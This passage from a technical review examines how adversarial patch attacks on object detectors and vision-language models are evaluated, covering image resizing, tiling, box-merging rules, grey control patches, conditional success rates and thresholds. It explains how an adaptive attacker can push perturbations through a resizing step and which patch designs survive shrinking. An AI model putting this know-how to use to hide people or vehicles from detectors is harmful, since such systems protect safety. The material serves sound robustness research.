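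It is odd that halving the frame size once weakened the attack so little, when halving it again removed nearly all of its effect. YOLOv2 resizes every input to a fixed size, often 416 or 608 pixels. If that size was 608 here, the half-size frames still held more detail than the network could take in, and the quarter-size frames held less. Niederhut suggests instead that shrinking may have smoothed away locally important detail, or that the video software may have used a different resizing algorithm from the usual one.

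### Three attacks that failed to replicate

Niederhut also tried to reproduce three published clothing attacks, including the "invisibility cloak" of Wu and colleagues. He tested each on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and none hid the wearer in any frame. Their developers had reported physical success rates against YOLOv2 of 50% for the cloak and 63% for another of the three, a printed T-shirt.

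The way Niederhut copied the patterns weakens this result. He opened each paper as a PDF, zoomed in until the figure filled the window, took a screenshot and had it printed on a shirt. If the publishing process had shrunk the figures, much of the pattern would have been lost before he copied it. He notes that a loss of 80 percentage points, about what he saw at quarter size, would have reduced success rates between 40% and 60% to zero.

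His tests differed in other ways too. His copy of the T-shirt pattern seems to have been smaller than the original, and the printing company had trouble producing patterns at the right size. For the third attack, InvisibiliTee, the developers had never tested the pattern on a real shirt, so he had no physical result to replicate and had to guess the layout. He also filmed outdoors at close range with a single person.

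The patterns had some effect. The cloak lowered Faster R-CNN's mean confidence from 0.98 to 0.73, which still counts as a failure at a threshold of 0.4. Niederhut argues that a good attack should survive small errors in copying and placement. That is reasonable for a real-world attack, but a screenshot of a figure may introduce much more than a small error. The replication shows that these patterns are fragile when copied from a PDF. Testing the original claims would require the original image files, printed at the original size.

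### Pixels and metres

For a printed patch, the size in pixels depends on the ground resolution, meaning the width of ground that one pixel covers. If a patch is $s$ metres wide and each pixel covers $g$ metres, its width in the image is

$$n = \frac{s}{g}$$

pixels. For the 160-pixel xView patch of Hartnett and colleagues, the 1.2-metre print was only about a fortieth as wide as the ground the patch would cover in a satellite image.

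They filmed from a drone, though, not a satellite. If the camera had a field of view of about 65 degrees, a 1,920-pixel-wide frame filmed from 120 metres up would cover about 150 metres of ground, or 8 centimetres per pixel. The table includes this estimate.

| Images | Ground per pixel | Ground under a 160-pixel patch | Width of the 1.2-metre print |
|---|---|---|---|
| xView satellite images | 30 cm | 48 m | 4 pixels |
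| COWC aircraft images | 15 cm | 24 m | 8 pixels |
| Drone video (estimate) | 8 cm | 13 m | 15 pixels |

On this estimate, the print appeared in the drone footage at about a tenth of its optimised size, rather than a fortieth. That is still far more shrinkage than the 10% that removed the effect in the digital examples. The researchers could have used the same calculation to spot the problem before printing anything. A patch would have to be about 13 metres across to appear 160 pixels wide from that height, which is too large for a Jeep.

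Attacks can avoid this problem by tying the patch's size to the object. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, do this in their attack on aircraft detectors. For an object with a box $w$ pixels wide and $h$ pixels high, they make the patch a square with sides of

$$\sqrt{r\,w\,h}$$

pixels, where $r$ is the share of the box that the patch should cover. The patch in the 4K example covers 27% of the car's box, and it covers the same share after shrinking. This makes $r$ a useful number to report, because it doesn't change when someone resizes the image. But it doesn't show how much detail the patch has left, so readers also need its width in pixels at the network's input.

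The attacker can also favour patterns that still work after the image is shrunk. In *ARMOR*, the attacker penalises differences between neighbouring pixels so that the patch keeps its effect at low resolution. Broad areas of colour survive averaging much better than speckles do. Woo and Lee use the same kind of penalty, and also vary the patch's size and angle during optimisation.

There is some evidence that patches made this way tolerate changes of scale. The roof patch that Woo and Lee describe measures 200 by 160 pixels, and the print measures 1,189 by 841 millimetres. If the pattern filled the sheet, printing stretched it by about 13% in one direction. That is slightly more than the distortion that defeated Hartnett and colleagues' patch, yet the printed patches still lowered the detector's objectness scores in Du and colleagues' outdoor tests. The optimisation may not be the reason,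 because the two outdoor tests differed in many other ways, including camera height. Still, not all patches seem to be extremely sensitive to scale.

### Attacks that include the resizing step

Most of these tests used attacks that took no account of the later resizing. An adaptive attacker would include that step, and the mathematics is simple. Ordinary resizing makes each new pixel a weighted average of old ones. If $x$ is the original image, $y$ the resized one and $R$ the table of weights, the gradient that guides the attack passes straight back through the resizing:

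$$y = Rx, \qquad \nabla_x L = R^{\top}\,\nabla_y L$$

Here $L$ is the detector's error, which the attacker wants to increase.

Shrinking an image before detection may not protect against whole-image attacks. Suppose the software shrinks a 4K frame to 640 pixels wide by averaging each 6-by-6 block of pixels, and an attacker has a perturbation that fools the detector on the smaller image while changing no pixel value by more than 8. The attacker can copy each pixel's change to every pixel in the matching block of the 4K frame. Averaging then recreates the perturbation almost exactly, apart from rounding and pixels that were already nearly black or white, and no pixel in the 4K frame has changed by more than 8 either. Some resizing methods make the attack easier. Nearest-neighbour resizing would keep only one pixel in each block, so the attacker could leave the other 35 unchanged.

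A patch attacker can't spread changes in this way because they control only the 16-by-16 square on the roof, which shrinks to about 7 pixels across whatever colours they choose. Shrinking therefore limits even an adaptive patch attack, but mainly when the object is so small that the detector performs poorly too.

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) attacked AlexNet, an image classifier that takes images 227 pixels square. They used DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. They shrank the attacked images, enlarged them back to 227 pixels and ran the network again on 2,000 test images. They repeated the test with the perturbations made five and ten times as strong.

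| Shrunk to | Accuracy without attack | Fooled, original strength | Fooled, 5 times | Fooled, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not shrunk | 57.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 pixels | 55.8% | 32.8% | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| 150 pixels | 53.5% | 35.6% | 89.3% | 95.7% |
| 120 pixels | 51.8% | 36.2% | 83.0% | 92.9% |
| 100 pixels | 48.1% | 41.7% | 74.8% | 88.3% |

At the original strength, shrinking the images slightly cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 33%. Shrinking them further raises it to 42%, while accuracy keeps falling. The network probably changes its label for some of these images because of the shrinking alone. A study that tested only one size could make the defence look strong or fairly weak, depending on the size.

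DeepFool is easy to disrupt because it stops as soon as the label changes, leaving no margin. Strengthening its perturbations restores most of the effect, and even at ten times the strength they are only about 2% as large as the image by the measure Jetley and colleagues use. Jetley and colleagues then restricted DeepFool to changes that survive shrinking, which they liken to a white-box attack on the network and the resizing step together. They report that the restricted attack is as effective as the original attack was on the unmodified network.

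*Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019) provides the nearest equivalent for detectors. It describes a defence that blurs each image to limit the effect of a patch, and reports that an attacker who knows about the filter can still create adversarial patches. Blurring removes fine detail much as shrinking does, but doesn't change the size of the patch or the object, so the result may not carry over to small objects in large frames.

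Testing a detector with an attack that ignores resizing is still useful. It shows whether an existing attack, used as published, would work on a particular system, which matters because many real attackers may not know the system's input size. It can also show that a dramatic result depends on one exact image size, as the AFOG test did. But it can't show that resizing makes a detector robust. That claim would require separate results for the adaptive attack, like those *ARMOR* reports for attackers who know about its defence.

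### How tiling works

A widely used framework for tiling is SAHI, short for slicing-aided hyper inference. For the 4K frame, tiling works like this:

1. The software cuts the frame into overlapping tiles. With tiles 640 pixels square and an overlap of 20%, or 128 pixels, a new tile starts every 512 pixels. That takes 8 columns and 4 rows, so 32 tiles.
2. The detector processes each tile as if it were a separate photograph.
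3. The software shifts each box to its position in the full frame.
4. It merges boxes that seem to show the same object and discards those with low confidence.

The main drawback of tiling is computing time, since the detector runs 32 times instead of once. *ROI-Gated SAHI* (2026) notes that much of this time is spent on tiles that contain only background, and proposes a faster system that uses a small network to choose which regions to tile. An adaptive attack should include that network too, because the detector can't find a car in a tile it never receives.

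Because the tiles overlap, any object no longer than the overlap appears whole in at least one tile. This includes the 48-pixel car, but a lorry 300 pixels long might not appear whole in any tile. *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning* (2025) describes this problem for landing drones. As the drone descends, objects grow in the image until tiles that were large enough at higher altitude start to cut them into pieces.

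When an object is cut by a tile boundary, merging the detections from different tiles may leave duplicate boxes. In an example from Becker and colleagues, one tile shows a whole object and its neighbour shows only part of it. The two boxes have an IoU of 0.41. The usual rule treats boxes as duplicates only when their IoU is above 0.5, so it keeps both, and one counts as a correct detection and the other as a false one.

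A common remedy is to divide the shared area by the area of the smaller box instead of by the union. A partial box that lies entirely inside the whole one then scores 1 and is removed if it has the lower confidence. Becker and colleagues found this the best rule for merging finished boxes in their tests.

The choice of rule could also affect an attack. Suppose the patch on the car's roof makes the detector report a false car, exactly as big as the patch, with higher confidence than the real one. The IoU of the two boxes is 0.27, so the usual rule keeps both. The alternative rule gives a score of 1 and discards the box with lower confidence, which is the correct one. The same patch therefore causes a false alarm under the usual rule but hides the real car under the alternative. This follows from the arithmetic of the rules, and an evaluator could check how often it happens by merging the same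 boxes both ways.

### How much of the benefit is resolution

Studies of tiling usually report large gains on small objects, but Becker and colleagues argue that many of them use a weak baseline. Those studies compare tiles with a whole image shrunk to a low resolution, so the objects in the tiles are also larger. Feeding the detector the whole image at a higher resolution would also make the objects larger, without tiling.

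Becker and colleagues separated the two effects by training detectors at several resolutions. They used VisDrone, with images typically about 1,360 pixels wide, and DOTA, with aerial images several thousand pixels wide. The results are for two sizes of one detector, with standard merging of finished boxes. VisDrone scores are averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, while DOTA scores use only 0.5.

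| Dataset and input | YOLOv10s | YOLOv10m |
|---|---|---|
| VisDrone, whole image at 1,280 pixels | 33.66 | 36.81 |
| VisDrone, 1,280 pixels plus tiles | 35.00 | 37.66 |
| VisDrone, whole image at 2,048 pixels | 38.47 | 41.03 |
| DOTA, whole image at 1,024 pixels | 55.80 | 58.44 |
| DOTA, 1,024 pixels plus tiles | 64.86 | 64.57 |
| DOTA, whole image at 2,048 pixels | 65.50 | 67.39 |
| DOTA, 2,048 pixels plus tiles | 68.46 | 68.13 |

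On VisDrone, adding tiles raised the smaller detector's score by 1.3 points, while a higher resolution without tiles raised it by 4.8. The higher resolution also scored higher than tiling for every other detector that could be trained at 2,048 pixels. It was also faster, since the 2,048-pixel pass took about 10 milliseconds per image and adding tiles to it raised the time to about 51.

On DOTA, tiles added 9.1 points to the smaller detector when the baseline was 1,024 pixels, but only 3.0 when it was 2,048. For the larger detector, the gain fell from 6.1 points to 0.7. The higher-resolution baseline therefore removed most of the apparent benefit on these images. Tiling still helped, partly because training at much more than 2,048 pixels exceeded the memory of the researchers' graphics card. With a new merging method that combines the network's raw outputs before the final boxes are chosen,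 tiles scored 4.3 to 5.6 points higher than the 2,048-pixel pass.

When Becker and colleagues kept SAHI's tiles and replaced only its merging method, scores on DOTA rose by 2.3 to 4.0 points. Two studies could therefore use the same detector on the same tiles and still report clean scores several points apart.

None of these tests involved an attack, but they matter for adversarial evaluations because an evaluator who compares tiles with a shrunken frame changes the size of every object and patch as well as the tiling. If the attack works better on tiles, the cause could be that the patch has more pixels.

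Becker and colleagues also found that recall is lower for naturally small objects than for large objects shrunk to the same apparent size. Halving the resolution of large objects lowered their recall by only 0.03, but recall for the naturally small objects was a further 0.09 lower. They suggest that this is because other objects often hide or crowd small ones. An evaluator who simulates greater height by shrinking photographs may therefore overestimate the detector's clean accuracy.

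### Does cutting an image into chips matter?

Hartnett and colleagues cut the large xView images into "chips" 512 pixels square. They say in a footnote that this has little effect on Faster R-CNN's predictions, because the detector already considers many separate regions of an image. According to them, the main effect is that no region can extend beyond its chip.

Cutting a clean image into tiles probably does little by itself when objects keep their size. On DOTA, Becker and colleagues ran detectors on whole images at native resolution and merged the results with those from a shrunken copy. This worked as well as merging results from tiles with those from the shrunken copy, though they used YOLO detectors for this comparison, not Faster R-CNN.

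The remark doesn't hold if the alternative to chips is to shrink the whole image. At 0.3 metres per pixel, a car 5 metres long covers about 17 pixels. Shrinking the image from 3,000 pixels wide to 1,000 would reduce the car's length to fewer than 6 pixels, and the detector would probably miss it.

Cutting images into chips also changes how much of the scene a patch covers. A patch 320 pixels wide covers 39% of a 512-pixel chip, and a patch 160 pixels wide covers 10%. In an uncut image 3,000 pixels square, they would cover about 1% and 0.3%. One patch per chip therefore hides far more of the scene than one patch per image, even if the pattern has no effect on the detector. This study measures mAP under attack with a patch in every chip, whereas a real attacker who laid one such patch on the ground would affect only the chips that contained it.

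Cutting an image into chips also limits how far a patch's effect can reach. In the xView examples that Hartnett and colleagues show, the patch made the detector miss real objects elsewhere in the same chip. If the detector processes each chip separately, a patch in one chip can't affect detections in another.

### Repeated chances

When tiles overlap, the detector processes some objects more than once. With a 20% overlap, a car's centre that is away from the edges of the frame falls in one tile 56% of the time, two tiles 38% of the time and four tiles 6% of the time. An attack that hides a car has to succeed in every tile where the detector could find it, while an attack that invents a car only has to succeed in one tile, provided the false box survives merging. Tiling could therefore make a detector more robust to hiding attacks and less robust to inventing ones.

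Two overlapping tiles give the detector two chances to find a car, but the chances are far from independent because both tiles show the same car and patch at the same size. Only the surroundings and the position within the tile differ. If the chances were independent, an attack that hides a car in 70% of tiles would hide it in both tiles only 49% of the time. For a patch on the roof, the true figure is probably much closer to 70% than to 49%. A patch beside the car is more likely to fall partly outside one of the tiles.

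Some work on classifiers suggests that examining an image several times can improve robustness. In *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems*, Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy (2024) tested two systems that process an image through a series of low-resolution crops. Under PGD attacks transferred from another network, one of them, GFNet, classified 58% of images correctly, compared with 31% for an ordinary network of the same basic type.

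GFNet had also trained on low-resolution images, and Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference to both this training and the repeated looks. The attacker knew nothing about the crops, but an adaptive attacker could optimise against all of them at once, as with overlapping tiles.

### The missing comparison

There seems to be no published study that runs the same attack on the same detector with and without tiling. The experiment would need four conditions, because scale and tiling have to vary separately:

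| | Objects at native size | Objects at a sixth of native size |
|---|---|---|
| Whole frame in one pass | 3,840-pixel input | 640-pixel input |
| Tiles | 640-pixel tiles from the original frame | Tiles about 107 pixels wide from the shrunken frame |

Comparing the columns would show the effect of scale, and comparing the rows would show the effect of tiling. A study that tested only 640-pixel tiles and a 640-pixel frame could not separate the two effects. The study should also train the detector at each scale, as Becker and colleagues did. Otherwise a low clean score could just mean that the training data had no objects of that size.

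Each condition needs at least three versions of the images: clean, with an unoptimised patch, and with a patch optimised for that condition. Testing every optimised patch in all four conditions would show how well each transfers. If a patch made for the 640-pixel frame failed on tiles but a patch made for tiles succeeded, the tiling would have defeated only an attacker who didn't know about it.

The results should also be split by the car's size in pixels. *AdvScene* (2026) similarly splits attack success by viewing conditions instead of reporting one average, and adds a measure called attack gain, which counts only the extra failures that the patch causes. At 8 pixels, a detector might miss 60% of cars without a patch and 65% with one. The patch would have added only 5 percentage points, even though the raw success rate of 65% would look serious.

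The evaluator should also place some cars across the edges of tiles and some well inside them, and try more than one rule for merging the boxes. The evaluator should count false alarms per frame separately, since the detector can produce them in any of the 32 tiles.

An adaptive attack on tiles wouldn't necessarily need much computing power or memory. At 20% overlap, the patch appears in at most four tiles, except at a few positions near the edges of the frame, and the attacker can ignore the other tiles. Optimising against the whole 3,840-pixel frame in one pass would probably need far more memory, because the network has to store intermediate results for the entire image.

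## Control patches, patch size and thresholds

A patch on a car's roof hides part of the car, whatever its pattern, so even a plain grey square would lower a detector's score. An evaluator who compares only the clean and attacked scores counts that loss as part of the attack's effect. A control patch has the same size and position as the adversarial patch but no optimised pattern, so it shows how much an ordinary patch lowers the score.

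### What a plain patch does

Wu and colleagues ran this control in 2019 by pasting grey rectangles, random noise and optimised patches over the people in COCO photographs. The table gives AP for people. The last column is the number of AP points lost under the grey patch divided by the number lost under a patch optimised on the same detector.

| Detector | Clean | Random noise | Grey | Optimised | Grey loss as a share of optimised loss |
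|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 63.6 | 52.0 | 48.0 | 10.7 | 29% |
| YOLOv3 | 81.6 | 70.0 | 65.6 | 17.8 | 25% |
| Faster R-CNN (R50-C4) | 78.7 | 53.0 | 45.9 | 24.5 | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN (R50-FPN) | 82.2 | 59.8 | 50.0 | 23.5 | 55% |

On both versions of Faster R-CNN, a grey rectangle did more than half the damage of the optimised patch.

The choice of control matters too. Random noise did less damage than grey on all eight detectors in the study (these four and their retrained copies), by 4 to 10 points. Using noise as the control would reduce the control's share for R50-FPN from 55% to 38%, and the difference would be attributed to the optimised pattern. The exact colour seems to matter much less. When Wu and colleagues used the plain colour they had found most harmful to YOLOv2, AP was 48.5, about the same as with grey.

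Without a control, a patch can seem to work on classes it wasn't made for. Wu and colleagues took a patch optimised to hide people, tested it on all 20 VOC classes and concluded that it transfers to almost all of them. For aeroplanes, it lowered AP from 77.5 to 2.0, but a plain grey patch lowered it to 3.0, so this result is almost no evidence that the pattern matters. The result for televisions is better evidence, since AP was 75.4 without a patch, 61.8 with the grey patch and 12.4 with the optimised one. A patch optimised to hide horses lowered AP for horses to 27.9, while the grey patch lowered it further, to 22.7.

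For their printed posters, they added a better control, the best digital patch held upside down. It had the same size, colours and shapes as the upright patch but performed poorly, which is good evidence that the detectors were reacting to the specific pattern and not just to something large and colourful.

In Woo and Lee's aerial tests, the random pattern on the car's roof reduced mAP 72% as much as the optimised one did, but reduced confidence, measured by AORR, only 40% as much. Woo and Lee conclude that the optimised patterns cause most of the drop, which fits the AORR results but not the mAP results.

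Their control for the patch around the car, strips of random pattern on the ground beside it, lowered mAP from 56.22 to 27.28. Because the strips didn't cover the car, occlusion can't explain much of the drop. They may have produced false boxes or replaced surroundings that the detector relies on. A control patch therefore measures the effect of adding any strange object to the scene, including but not limited to the effect of covering pixels.

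Controls can also have very little effect. Hartnett and colleagues' random patches, for example, left their OATML detector's mAP at 0.71. In *CDUPatch*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) put plain coloured boards on vehicles seen by a visible-light camera and an infrared camera. The boards succeeded in 2.9% to 10.9% of cases, compared with 71.5% (visible) and 75.6% (infrared) for the optimised patch. White was the most successful of the five colours on both cameras. Every colour did better in infrared, where a board's temperature also makes it visible, so a control for an infrared attack has to match the patch in temperature as well as in size.

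### Three ways to correct for it

Suppose two detectors each find the person in all 100 test photographs. Detector A still finds 90 of them with a grey patch and 30 with an adversarial patch. Detector B finds 40 with the grey patch and 10 with the adversarial patch. For now, assume that each detector finds everyone under the grey patch whom it finds under the adversarial one.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
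|---|---|---|
| Found without a patch | 100 | 100 |
| Found with grey patch | 90 | 40 |
| Found with adversarial patch | 30 | 10 |
| Uncorrected loss | 70% | 90% |
| Subtracting the control's loss | 60 points | 30 points |
| Reporting both losses | 10% and 70% | 60% and 90% |
| Counting only people found under grey | 67% | 75% |

Subtraction makes A look twice as vulnerable as B, while the conditional rate in the last row makes B look slightly more vulnerable. If $g$ is the number of people found under the grey patch and $a$ the number found under attack, subtraction gives $g - a$ and conditioning gives $(g - a)/g$. These are again the absolute and relative drops, measured from the grey score instead of the clean one.

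Subtraction misleads when the control does a lot of damage. For B, only 40 people were still detected with the control, so even a perfect attack couldn't score above 40 points. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* also subtracts the control's effect, but its control does less damage. Grey patches, averaged over eleven shades, lowered the AP of its YOLOv10 detector from 0.59 to 0.52, and the largest further drop in its simplest experiment was 0.16. Grey therefore accounts for about 30% of the total drop, which leaves plenty of room for the attack to show an effect.

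Conditioning removes the cap but excludes everyone whom a plain patch hides. B misses 90 of 100 people under attack, and it would miss 60 of those behind plain grey card. Someone deciding whether to rely on B needs the 90% miss rate, because the conditional rate measures only how much the optimisation adds.

The conditional success rate can also be above zero for a harmless patch. Suppose a detector always finds 50 of 100 people behind a plain patch, never finds 30, and finds the other 20 about half the time, depending on small details of the patch. It finds 60 people behind a grey patch and a slightly different 60 behind a second plain patch. About 5 of the people found behind the grey patch are missed behind the second, so the second patch gets a conditional success rate of 8% even though it was not optimised. Subtracting one detection rate from the other would give zero. An evaluator can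 measure this effect by running another unoptimised patch on the images where the detector still found the person behind the grey one.

Reporting both losses is the safest of the three for readers, who can do the subtraction themselves. But the two totals don't show how far the detections under grey and under attack overlap. If 10 of the 30 people A finds under attack were missed under grey, the conditional rate is 78%, not 67%. To show the overlap, a study would have to publish the result for each image, or at least the number found under grey only, under attack only, under both and under neither.

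Some corrections that look similar to using a control patch don't remove the effect of covering pixels. Attack gain, the measure from *AdvScene*, corrects for difficult viewpoints, but its baseline has no patch, so any effect that a grey square would also have had is still attributed to the attack.

### Eleven models behind a grey square

Liang, Luo and Yuan introduced conditional attack success rate (cASR) in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*. They wanted to compare detectors with vision-language models, which take an image and a written request, such as "locate the person", and write out the coordinates of a box. These models give no confidence score, so AP doesn't suit them. Let $G$ be the set of images on which a model's box still matches the person, with an IoU of at least $\tau$, under a grey patch. Let $f_i$ be 1 if no box on image $i$ reaches $\tau$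 under the adversarial patch, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$cASR = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} f_i$$

The default $\tau$ is 0.5. Every image contains exactly one person. The validation set has 331 images: 155 from COCO, 135 from VOC and 41 from a collection of people in adversarial T-shirts. Those shirts were designed to fool older detectors and had no visible effect on the models tested here. Another 999 images come from Waymo's street scenes, filmed from a car. None of the patches were optimised on such scenes.

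The researchers optimised one patch per model with white-box access, using 1,324 separate images. They pasted the patch digitally over the middle of each person, making its sides half as long as the shorter side of the person's bounding box. If the box is three times as tall as it is wide, the patch covers about 8% of it. The researchers did not print any patches, so "physical" in the paper's title describes the kind of attacker, not the test.

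The first three models in the table are detectors with fixed classes, the next three search for objects named in a text prompt, and the last five are vision-language models with 1.3 to 3.1 billion parameters. All figures are percentages. The clean validation score pools the three image sources, and the three middle columns add up to cASR, apart from rounding.

| Model | Clean | cASR | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere | Clean, Waymo | cASR, Waymo |
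|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 94.9 | 78.3 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 74.5 | 86.1 |
| YOLO26s | 94.9 | 65.3 | 62.2 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 75.5 | 38.7 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 94.3 | 61.9 | 53.5 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 65.8 | 80.4 |
| YOLO-World | 97.3 | 18.2 | 15.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 75.2 | 25.3 |
| GDINO-Tiny | 97.9 | 63.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 | 89.8 | 62.1 |
| GDINO-Base | 99.1 | 54.9 | 29.9 | 10.7 | 14.3 | 90.7 | 40.2 |
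| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 90.0 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 51.1 | 9.6 |
| InternVL3-2B | 95.5 | 57.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 27.6 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 97.6 | 20.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 | 90.3 | 39.7 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 96.4 | 55.2 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 86.7 | 15.4 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 94.6 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 87.8 | 5.8 |

Detectors range from 18.2% to 78.3% and vision-language models from 9.2% to 57.7%. The ranges overlap so much that replacing a detector with a vision-language model doesn't necessarily make a system harder to attack.

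Liang and colleagues link how a model fails to how it outputs boxes. InternVL3 and PaliGemma begin a box with a special token, and if the attack makes that token unlikely, no box appears. The other three vision-language models write coordinates as ordinary text, so they nearly always produce a box, and the attack can succeed only by moving it. This explanation fits the middle columns well, but it is based on only two models that use a special token and three that don't.

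It also weakens the case that the three text-writing models are robust. The attack was designed to suppress the start of a box, which is a poor way to attack a model that always writes one. An attack designed to move the box might work far better, but this study did not include one.

The wording of the request also affects cASR. The patch for MiniCPM-V had a cASR of 9.2% with the request used during optimisation and between 19.7% and 42.7% with three other phrasings of the same request. For LFM2.5-VL, the rate fell from 14.3% to between 1.3% and 2.3%. The ranking of the most robust models could easily change with the prompt.

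On the Waymo images, some models failed in a different way. InternVL3's missing boxes fell from 56.7% to 4.6%, while its boxes in the wrong place rose from 1.0% to 29.5%. Liang and colleagues consider a wrong box more dangerous than a missing one, because later parts of a system can detect that a box is missing. That is true if the query is for a person already known to be there. On an ordinary street, a car's detector often returns an empty list, so later parts of the system would have no reason to flag another one.

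### Each model gets its own images

Conditioning on the grey patch means that each model is scored on a different set of images. This probably matters little on the validation set, where all the clean scores are at least 90%. It matters a lot on Waymo, where MiniCPM-V found the person in about 510 of 999 images without a patch but in only 366 with a grey one. The grey patch alone therefore removed at least 28% of the model's detections, and the optimised pattern removed only 9.6% of the remaining 366. The resulting cASR of 9.6% makes the model look robust, even though an attacker could do fairly well against it with a plain grey patch.

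Strangely, InternVL3 detected more people with a grey square over their middles (305) than without a patch (about 276), so at least 29 detections must have appeared only with the patch. Some of this model's results seem to depend on small details of the image, as with the 20 borderline people in the example above, and part of its 35.4% may be the same kind of noise.

Liang and colleagues don't tabulate how many images each model lost to the grey patch. They argue that the patch mainly affects models that draw tight boxes, because those boxes lose overlap when the middle of the person is covered, and that uncorrected success rates would penalise these models for their precision. This may be right for some of the detectors, but it is a less obvious explanation for MiniCPM-V, which had the second-lowest clean score on Waymo.

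A study could also score every model on the images that all of them get right under the grey patch. This would make the comparison fair, but the shared images would be the easiest ones, and Waymo would have at most 305 of them. Reporting both rates, with the size of each set, would show whether the choice of images affects the ranking.

The size of the set also determines how precise the rate is. GDINO-Base failed on 24 of the 41 T-shirt images (58.5%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 72%. *InfraPatch* (2026), an attack on vision-language models that process infrared images, reports such intervals alongside the numbers of valid images and successes. It also includes two controls that help separate the effect of the pattern from that of its placement: unoptimised patches of equal area and an optimised patch in a random position.

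### Moving the thresholds

The cASR figures for detectors use a confidence threshold of 0.5 for the three with fixed classes and 0.3 for the three that take text. Liang and colleagues chose these values because they are conventional. They also repeated the test at lower and higher thresholds. The table gives cASR:

| Detector | Lowest threshold (0.1) | Conventional threshold | Highest threshold tested |
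|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 67.2% | 78.3% at 0.5 | 83.8% at 0.7 |
| YOLO26s | 40.7% | 65.3% at 0.5 | 67.9% at 0.7 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 34.7% | 61.9% at 0.5 | 68.6% at 0.7 |
| YOLO-World | 11.1% | 18.2% at 0.3 | 23.1% at 0.4 |
| GDINO-Tiny | 4.5% | 63.6% at 0.3 | 81.2% at 0.4 |
| GDINO-Base | 3.6% | 54.9% at 0.3 | 77.4% at 0.4 |

GDINO-Tiny looks almost immune at a threshold of 0.1, but at 0.4 it looks even more vulnerable than YOLO11s does at its conventional threshold. In most images, the patch seems to lower the person's score to between those two values without removing the box. YOLO-World is more vulnerable than GDINO-Tiny at 0.1 and far less vulnerable at 0.3.

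Setting the detectors' thresholds to 0.1 also changes how they compare with vision-language models, which have no threshold to adjust. InternVL3's cASR of 57.7% is higher than that of two of the six detectors at the conventional thresholds and five of the six at 0.1.

A low threshold, however, lets in more false boxes, which cASR doesn't count. With one person per image, a detector that returned fifty boxes would pass as long as one of them fitted. A fairer comparison would set the detectors' thresholds so that they all raise the same number of false alarms per clean image, and then keep those thresholds fixed. Wu and colleagues used a related rule for most of their physical tests, choosing the threshold with the best F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, on separate COCO images.

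Long and colleagues found the same trend with YOLOv5, where attack success rose from 64.0% to 75.6% as the threshold increased from 0.3 to 0.7. The patch stayed the same and only the confidence required to report a vehicle changed, but they describe the result as stronger attack effectiveness under stricter thresholds.

The IoU threshold most affects models that always return a box. When Liang and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 0.9, the cASR of Qwen3-VL, which returned a box every time, rose from 20.1% to 95.6%. InternVL3's rose only from 57.7% to 62.8%, because most of its failures were missing boxes, which count as failures at any threshold.

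An IoU threshold of 0.9 is very strict. If a person's box is 100 pixels wide, a sideways shift of just over 5 pixels lowers the IoU to 0.9. Much of Qwen3-VL's increase could therefore come from small displacements that few users would notice. The researchers also don't specify whether they selected the grey-patch images again at each threshold, as the formula implies. If they kept the images selected at 0.5, some boxes would already have failed at 0.9 under the grey patch.

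Other studies define success differently. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* counts an attack as failed if any predicted box overlaps the person. Under that rule, the 10.7% of cases in which GDINO-Base drew a box around the patch would no longer count as successes, because that box overlaps the person wearing the patch. Many of the cases with a box "elsewhere" would probably stop counting too, since a box with an IoU of 0.49 belongs to that group. Wu and colleagues use a middle category, partial success, for a box that covers less than half the person.

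The right overlap threshold depends on what the box is used for. A car that brakes for anything in its path may need only some overlap between the box and the object, but a system that estimates distance from the height of the box would get the distance badly wrong if the box were the size of the patch.

### Larger patches

A larger patch can reduce detection more just by covering the object, and it also has more space for an optimised pattern. Niederhut argues that published attacks on people have become more successful mainly because the patches have grown. To test this, he optimised two patches against YOLOv2, one at 30% of the size of the person's box and one at 20%, and had each printed on shirts in two sizes. A fifth shirt had a black-and-white checkerboard.

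| Shirt | Printed size | Success rate | Mean confidence for "person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised at 30%, large print | 35 × 25 cm | 43% | 0.33 |
| Optimised at 30%, small print | 25 × 19 cm | 22% | 0.50 |
| Optimised at 20%, small print | 25 × 19 cm | 2% | 0.64 |
| Optimised at 20%, large print | 35 × 25 cm | 0% | 0.70 |
| Checkerboard | not given | 0% | 0.83 |

The small print of the first patch had about half the area of the large print and about half its success rate. The two large prints were the same size, but one succeeded in 43% of frames and the other in none, so the pattern made at least as much difference as the area. Niederhut suggests that a very small patch may be hard to optimise. That would explain the weak second pattern, but it would mean that size matters during optimisation as well as on the shirt.

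His other evidence is a design repeated across a whole shirt, which reached 89% but also changed the pattern along with the area. The published results he collects don't rise steadily with size either. In physical tests against YOLOv2, the whole-shirt cloak of Wu and colleagues reached about 50%, less than the 63% that another study reported for a patch on part of a shirt. Wu and colleagues' large poster reached about 70%.

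The sample was also tiny, with one person wearing each shirt for about six seconds. The video frames are nearly identical, so the paper's narrow confidence intervals (0.33 ± 0.04 for the best patch) don't reflect how much the result might change with another person or street. The experiment supports the claim that area matters, but not the claim that area is the main reason for the field's progress.

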